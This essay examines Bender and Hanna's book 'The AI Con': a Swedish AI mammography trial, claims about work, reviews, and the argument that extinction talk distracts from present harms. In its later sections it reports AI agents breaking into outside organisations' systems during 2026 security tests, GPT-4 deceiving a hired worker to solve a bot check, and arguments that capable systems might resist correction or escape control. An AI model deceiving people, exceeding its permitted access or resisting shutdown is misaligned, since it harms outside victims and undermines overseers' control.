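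Bender counts a lack of answers as a strong reason to say no. She and Hanna call this "strategic refusal", and since few employees can refuse alone, they also recommend union contracts like the one the screenwriters won in 2023. Bender told GeekWire that generative AI fails her test altogether. The use that came closest to passing was writing dialogue for minor video game characters, where facts don't matter, but she thought the dialogue might be bigoted.

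### A product that passes

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their breast scans read with or without AI.

The software takes an X-ray of the breast and produces a risk score with marks on suspicious areas. Radiologists find cancers in these images every day, so the input clearly contains the relevant information. In the trial's AI group, one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest scores, while in the other group two radiologists read every scan. The software learned from earlier patients' scans and from the work of the doctors who diagnosed them. A trial of accuracy can't show whether those doctors and patients had any say in this, so the question about labour stays open.

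The question about testing has a much better answer here than usual, because the researchers tried the system in ordinary screening, on the people it is meant for. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of the cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow tumours that would never have harmed anyone. Cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings are a better guide to benefit. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A clinic with different equipment or patients would also need to check that it gets similar results.

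Automation is partly meant to save time. In January 2026, ecancer reported that interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload. Women whose cancers are found earlier benefit, as do short-staffed clinics and the seller. Radiologists could lose out if managers used the time saved as a reason to cut jobs. A radiologist still reads every scan, so a patient with a complaint can hold a doctor responsible.

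So the system passes, or comes about as close as any medical product is likely to. That doesn't contradict Bender and Hanna, who count software that shows radiologists where to look as a "sensible" use of machine learning. They could fairly object to a headline saying that AI beats radiologists, since the trial compared radiologists using the software with radiologists working without it.

### Does AI mostly cheapen work?

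Hanna supports the claim about jobs partly with a story about programmers. On a Microsoft project, the company's Copilot tool proposed a fix that checked for an error without removing its cause, and the person in charge of the code then had to work to get it to write tests. She told Hendrix that this was only an anecdote, and backed it with a Danish survey of 25,000 workers in which new tasks took up whatever time the tools saved. She told GeekWire that the economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise productivity by only about 0.05% a year for a decade.

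The survey and the forecast both date from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how the coding tools of 2026 have affected output. They are also about productivity, and don't show that jobs got worse. Someone who saves an hour on writing a draft and spends it checking the machine's draft is no more productive, but their day is worse only if checking is duller than writing. The translators are better evidence for Hanna's view, because their pay fell without a matching drop in effort.

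Bender and Hanna mostly predict that jobs will get worse, and counting the layoffs that companies blame on AI wouldn't measure that. The count could also mislead, because an executive may prefer to blame AI for cuts that falling sales would have forced anyway. Testing the claim properly would require figures on pay and contracts in each trade. For now, it looks right for translators and plausible for illustrators, but unproven for work in general.

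A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, finds it curious that Bender and Hanna expect AI to replace jobs without making anyone more productive. Both can be true, since an employer can save money by replacing workers with AI that provides a worse service. But it does mean that layoffs can count only in favour of Bender and Hanna's view.

### Reviews

Most reviewers liked the book. Steven Poole in the *Guardian* enjoyed the sarcasm and was persuaded by Bender and Hanna's argument that relying on AI is bad for everyone. The review in *Science* credited them with tracing the hype from Cold War militarism to the present and showing whose economic interests it serves. *The ouroboros of hype* (Walters, 2025), in the design magazine *Eye*, recommended the book to casual readers, called it a plea for empathy at heart, and praised its checklist of questions.

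Alex Wilkins liked *The AI Con* less. His New Scientist review, *This new book is a one-sided attempt to puncture the AI bubble* (2025), calls it "a frustrating read" in its summary. He still thought many of its arguments about social harm were correct, whether or not AI systems are more powerful than Bender and Hanna suggest. The review page of the book's website quotes this praise but omits the complaint. The chapters on labour and public services would hold up even if AI proved much more capable than the book suggests, though the jokes about "mathy maths" would not.

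The harshest of the detailed reviews is LLRX's *Book Review* (2025), by a lawyer who once taught in a poor school district in West Virginia. He accuses Bender and Hanna of putting snark before substance and of failing to distinguish chatbots from older systems such as credit scoring. He also objects to how they treat an unnamed Wharton professor, whom they attack for saying that AI could be a great opportunity for equity in education. They reply that "a long history of ed tech" shows otherwise. The professor is Ethan Mollick, who later appeared on Conover's show, and the reviewer thinks that authors who boast of their citations should have named him and answered his evidence. That criticism seems fair, but it is unfair to say that they consider AI "always worthless", given what they say about radiology and spell-checkers.

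Critics who found Bender and Hanna one-sided had told them to begin by admitting that the technology was impressive. Hanna replied in 2023, before their book came out, that it already had many admirers and that "we don't have to celebrate it to criticize" it. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it works only if readers also hear from the other side.

### Can a charge of hype be wrong?

Bender and Hanna define hype as exaggeration, so a promise isn't hype if the product does what the seller promised. The answers to their questions can also favour a product, as the Swedish trial shows.

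In practice they don't always leave that possibility open. Bender told GeekWire that nobody will ever hear her say there are good things about AI, because she doesn't think AI is a thing. An automated system that works well then counts as automation rather than as a success for AI, while failures still count against AI. The LLRX reviewer describes a similar exchange in an interview with the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz, who told Bender and Hanna that ChatGPT had helped him get more out of a short trip to Paris. They told him not to worry about efficiency and to look at French newspapers and ask Parisians for tips. They may be right about how to enjoy Paris, but they didn't respond to his point that the product had been useful.

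It would help to judge each claim by the evidence at the time. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna list the promise that AI is "on the verge of doing science for us" among claims they consider mostly hype. That label was fair in late 2024, when the people making the promise had few results to support it. An AI system has since found the central algorithm in the 3-SAT refutation without human help, so critics who still call the promise hype need to say which scientific work AI can't do and how anyone could check.

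## The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Bender and Hanna think that people who fear AI can hype it as much as people who sell it, because warnings that AI might kill everyone exaggerate what the systems can do. They also think that politicians who worry about imaginary machines neglect the damage that real ones are doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, calls this the distraction argument. It cites other versions in a 2023 *Nature* editorial and in a blog post by David Thorstad, who argues that technology companies talk about existential risk to look responsible and so escape pressure over the harm they already do.

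### From the pause letter to the book

The pause letter of March 2023 covered more than extinction. Its questions, quoted in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, began with whether we should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and automate away all the jobs, before turning to the loss of control of civilization. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in that critique that misinformation, lost work and safety were real risks, but not in the way the letter implied.

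Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major were harsher. In their statement of 31 March, excerpted in Axbom (2023), they called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, the view that our actions matter most for their effect on the very distant future. According to *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* (Coldewey, 2023), they wanted people to look at harms including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in fewer hands. They asked for laws that would make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for their products' output.

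There would be good reason for that last demand, about language, even if talk of extinction had never distracted anybody. People who think of a chatbot as an agent that might go rogue may blame it for what it does, when the company that built it should be accountable. Mitchell put the complaint about distraction more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

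Two months later, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that the world should make the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in full in Goudarzi, 2023). Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*.

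Bender and Hanna made the case at length that August in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argued that company laboratories publish impressive reports, which outsiders can't check, about their own models, that people who fear extinction cite these reports, and that regulators end up attending to "imaginary scenarios". As an example, they cited the voluntary promises that AI companies had made to President Biden that summer, which they called toothless.

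*The AI Con* repeats the argument more bluntly, saying that "AI doomerism isn't worth taking seriously" (quoted in Wink, 2026, *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the “current harms”*). Bender and Hanna think nuclear weapons are the wrong comparison for AI. They prefer the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate without being seen, because they expect the harm to come from surveillance of people with little power.

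### Boosters and doomers as one camp

Bender told KQED in 2025 that boosters and doomers hold "the same position with just a different twist at the end". She said it is misleading to present them as the two ends of the debate, as newspapers often do. In her view, both groups believe that AI is a single thing, that it is coming soon and that nobody can stop it, and they disagree only about whether it will solve all our problems or kill us.

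The twist matters a lot, though. Two chemists can agree that a compound is powerful and disagree about whether anyone should sell it. The doomers' practical advice is often closer to Bender and Hanna's than to the boosters', since both groups want companies to slow down and governments to step in. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic who thinks language models are overrated, faulted Bender and Hanna for attacking the pause letter.

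Hanna's argument is partly about who is warning of extinction. She told KQED that boosters and doomers move in the same circles and that many of those working on AI safety are inside the industry. Altman and Hassabis are good examples, as they signed the extinction statement while running two of the companies most likely to bring the danger about. Her own example was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a forecast in which humanity dies in one of two endings. She said he works at OpenAI, but Daniel Kokotajlo had left in 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. She also said that these people don't oppose building AI, which is untrue of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a worldwide halt.

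Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres explain the overlap historically. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they recall that they were writing a paper on the ideologies behind the field when they came up with the acronym TESCREAL. It stands for these movements:

- **Transhumanism**, which hopes to improve human beings beyond their biological limits.
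- **Extropianism**, an optimistic and mostly libertarian form of transhumanism from the 1980s and 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism**, the expectation that machines will soon outstrip us and change everything.
- **Cosmism**, which wants our artificial descendants to spread through space.
- **Rationalism**, here meaning an online community that tries to reason better and has long worried about AI.
- **Effective altruism**, which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.
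- **Longtermism**.

Gebru and Torres trace this bundle back to eugenics. The connection is real, since Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. But this history can't show whether a forecast is wrong, and the label covers people who want opposite things. Globaia's outline of the bundle lists both Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil under singularitarianism. Kurzweil looks forward to humans merging with machines and to the end of disease, while Yudkowsky wants to stop the machines from being built.

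This history helps explain why Bender and Hanna turn down an alliance. Around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in late 2023, the American vice-president Kamala Harris linked the fear of catastrophe with concern about present harms. According to Wink, Bender and Hanna answer in their book that "the two fields start from different premises". Their own field starts from civil rights and equality.

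### The four premises

Put together from these texts, the argument has four premises:

1. Extinction scenarios have no sound basis.
2. Public attention and political effort are limited.
3. Talk of extinction draws them away from present harms.
4. Such talk flatters the companies' products, which gives the companies a reason to keep it going.

Bender and Hanna conclude that the public and its representatives should drop the subject of extinction and deal with present harms. The argument depends on the first premise more than it may seem to, because if the danger were real and large, giving it priority would not be a distraction, even if other problems got less attention. The fourth premise explains why the distraction persists, but the conclusion could hold without it.

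The *Scientific American* article lists many present harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, misinformation in languages other than English, and wage theft by software that manages workers. The book adds harm to the environment. As Walters quotes it, people "ostensibly concerned with the future of humanity" ought to be working to decarbonise, but are instead in "a mad dash towards ever-larger models".

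The environmental harm is one of the easier ones to measure. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). That is less than 2% of the world's consumption, and some of the data centres' use was unrelated to AI. But the International Energy Agency expects the total to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, and AI facilities to account for about three-quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026).

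### Whether the danger is imaginary

Researchers who worry about extinction argue that developers train a model until it behaves well in tests, rather than writing its aims into it, and can't yet confirm that it will behave well in situations they haven't tried. In their view, a system will usually achieve its aims better, whatever they are, if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so a capable system might resist correction without any malice. If it were also far cleverer than people, people might never regain control of it.

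Each step is open to dispute. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) challenges every step of the classic version, in which AI improves itself at an explosive rate, becomes superintelligent, and then turns out to have lethal aims. All three steps together are less likely than any one of them alone. If each had an even chance, given the ones before, the chance of all three would be one in eight.

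A one-in-eight chance of extinction would still be terrifying. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the more unlikely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance of an outcome like extinction if AI reached human level. That figure measures opinion, and nobody can check it against past cases. But Bender and Hanna can dismiss the subject altogether only if the chance is tiny, and showing that the forecasts are speculative doesn't show that it is.

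Bender and Hanna reply that the forecasts come from a field, now called AI safety, that grew up around speculation about superintelligence. Systems safety engineering, which studies how aircraft and power stations fail, works from real accidents instead. They dismiss AI safety's examples as "fake scenarios". A famous one is Nick Bostrom's machine that turns the world into paperclips because making paperclips is its only goal. Bender also argues, in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), that current tools share little with the thinking, feeling AIs of fiction. She may be right, but the researchers' argument doesn't depend on a machine having feelings.

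The complaint about fake scenarios was stronger when thought experiments were most of the evidence. In 2026, AI agents from several leading companies broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests, as Anthropic describes for its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). These break-ins were very far from extinction, and Bender and Hanna's principle of accountability fits them well, since people set up the tests and failed to seal them off. But the agents did pursue their tasks in ways their makers hadn't intended, which is what the researchers had warned about. A break-in is also a present harm, so it is hard to separate worries about present harms from the researchers' worries.

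Robert Wright, who writes about evolution and religion, raised a different challenge to Bender and Hanna when they came on his podcast in January 2026. He thinks AI is a threshold on the scale of the whole history of life and requires new forms of international governance (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026, *"The God Test" AI as Cosmic Reckoning, with Robert Wright*). One can believe that without selling AI or predicting extinction, so Wright doesn't fit comfortably in either camp.

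According to its running order, *The Case Against AI* (Wright, 2026) spends about five of its seventy minutes on getting beyond the spectrum of boosters and doomers, and about twenty on stochastic parrots, black boxes and whether AIs understand things. That seems the right proportion, because people who are sure that a chatbot only strings word forms together will find it absurd that its successors could escape control, and arguments about where attention goes won't change their minds. Still, whether a system could escape control depends more on what it can do than on whether it understands.

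### Whether attention to one takes from the other

Nobody seriously disputes the second premise. The third is a claim about cause and effect. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested part of it, and they cite Bender and Hanna's article as one source of the claim.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI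 was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, even after reading headlines about catastrophe. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised it slightly.

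In the second experiment, one result went the other way. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

So hearing about extinction probably doesn't make ordinary people care less about bias or lost jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but the experiments can't establish that. People can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but senators have limited time for hearings, foundations have limited budgets, and newspapers have limited space on their front pages. Reading five headlines once is also weak evidence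 for the effect of years of coverage.

Bender and Hanna's examples are mostly about people with that sort of power. *The AI Con* opens with a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked his guests for their "P(doom)", the probability they gave to catastrophe. Hanna told KQED that this was the wrong question when software was already helping to choose targets in Gaza. But the forum was the eighth of nine, and the others covered subjects such as work, elections, privacy and copyright.

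Lawmaking since then doesn't look like a simple trade-off between extinction risk and present harms either. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a year after the extinction statement, bans companies from scraping photographs off the internet to build face-recognition databases and puts safety duties on the makers of the most powerful models. Nobody knows, though, what Europe would have passed if extinction had never come up. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar view, but that forum's members have an obvious interest in the answer.

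In May 2026 the hosts of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 spent an episode on a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had held on "The Existential Threat of AI", with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute among the speakers. Hanna found it "really disappointing" to see Sanders going deeper into "the doomer space". But Sanders had already spent months warning about job losses and had called for a halt to new data centres, so he seems to have added existential risk to his earlier concerns.

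Neither the experiments nor Sanders can refute a subtler version of the third premise. Bender and Hanna complain that when boosters attack "AI safety", as the investor Marc Andreessen did in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, they treat the doomers as the only opposition. They also complain that researchers on present harms get ignored and funded differently. Voters could care a great deal about wrongful arrests while committees keep inviting experts on superintelligence. Testing this would require counting witnesses and grants over several years.

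People who fear extinction have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to push for regulation, found that campaigns about extinction had not mobilised people for long, and that concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. Some remedies would also address both concerns. A law that held companies responsible for what their systems do, which Bender and her co-authors called for in 2023, would cover both a chatbot that defames someone and an agent that breaks into a stranger's network.

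### Whether the warnings are advertising

Bender most recently stated the fourth premise to BBC Future, for an April 2026 article about why AI companies want people to be afraid of them. In remarks quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she called the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and said they draw public attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour.

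Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) offers evidence for this. It examines a well-known story in which GPT-4 tricked a hired worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep bots out. OpenAI told the story in its safety document for the model but left out the prompts and help that people had given GPT-4. These omissions made the model seem scarier and more impressive than it was in the test, and writers such as Yuval Noah Harari have repeated the story.

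A warning can be good publicity and also be true, however, and some of the warnings have had drawbacks for the companies. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so a cynic could still call the delay publicity.

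That is harder to say about the investigations. The US Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both companies. These inquiries concern actual incidents, not speeches about extinction. The companies had disclosed the break-ins themselves, but they are unlikely to have wanted the resulting investigations as marketing.

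Whether a story is "unsubstantiated," to use Bender's word, is a better test than who profits from it. OpenAI's GPT-4 story is weak by this test, because the company omitted facts that made the machine less remarkable. The reports of the 2026 break-ins are much better supported, since there were outside victims and, in OpenAI's case, an independent investigation.
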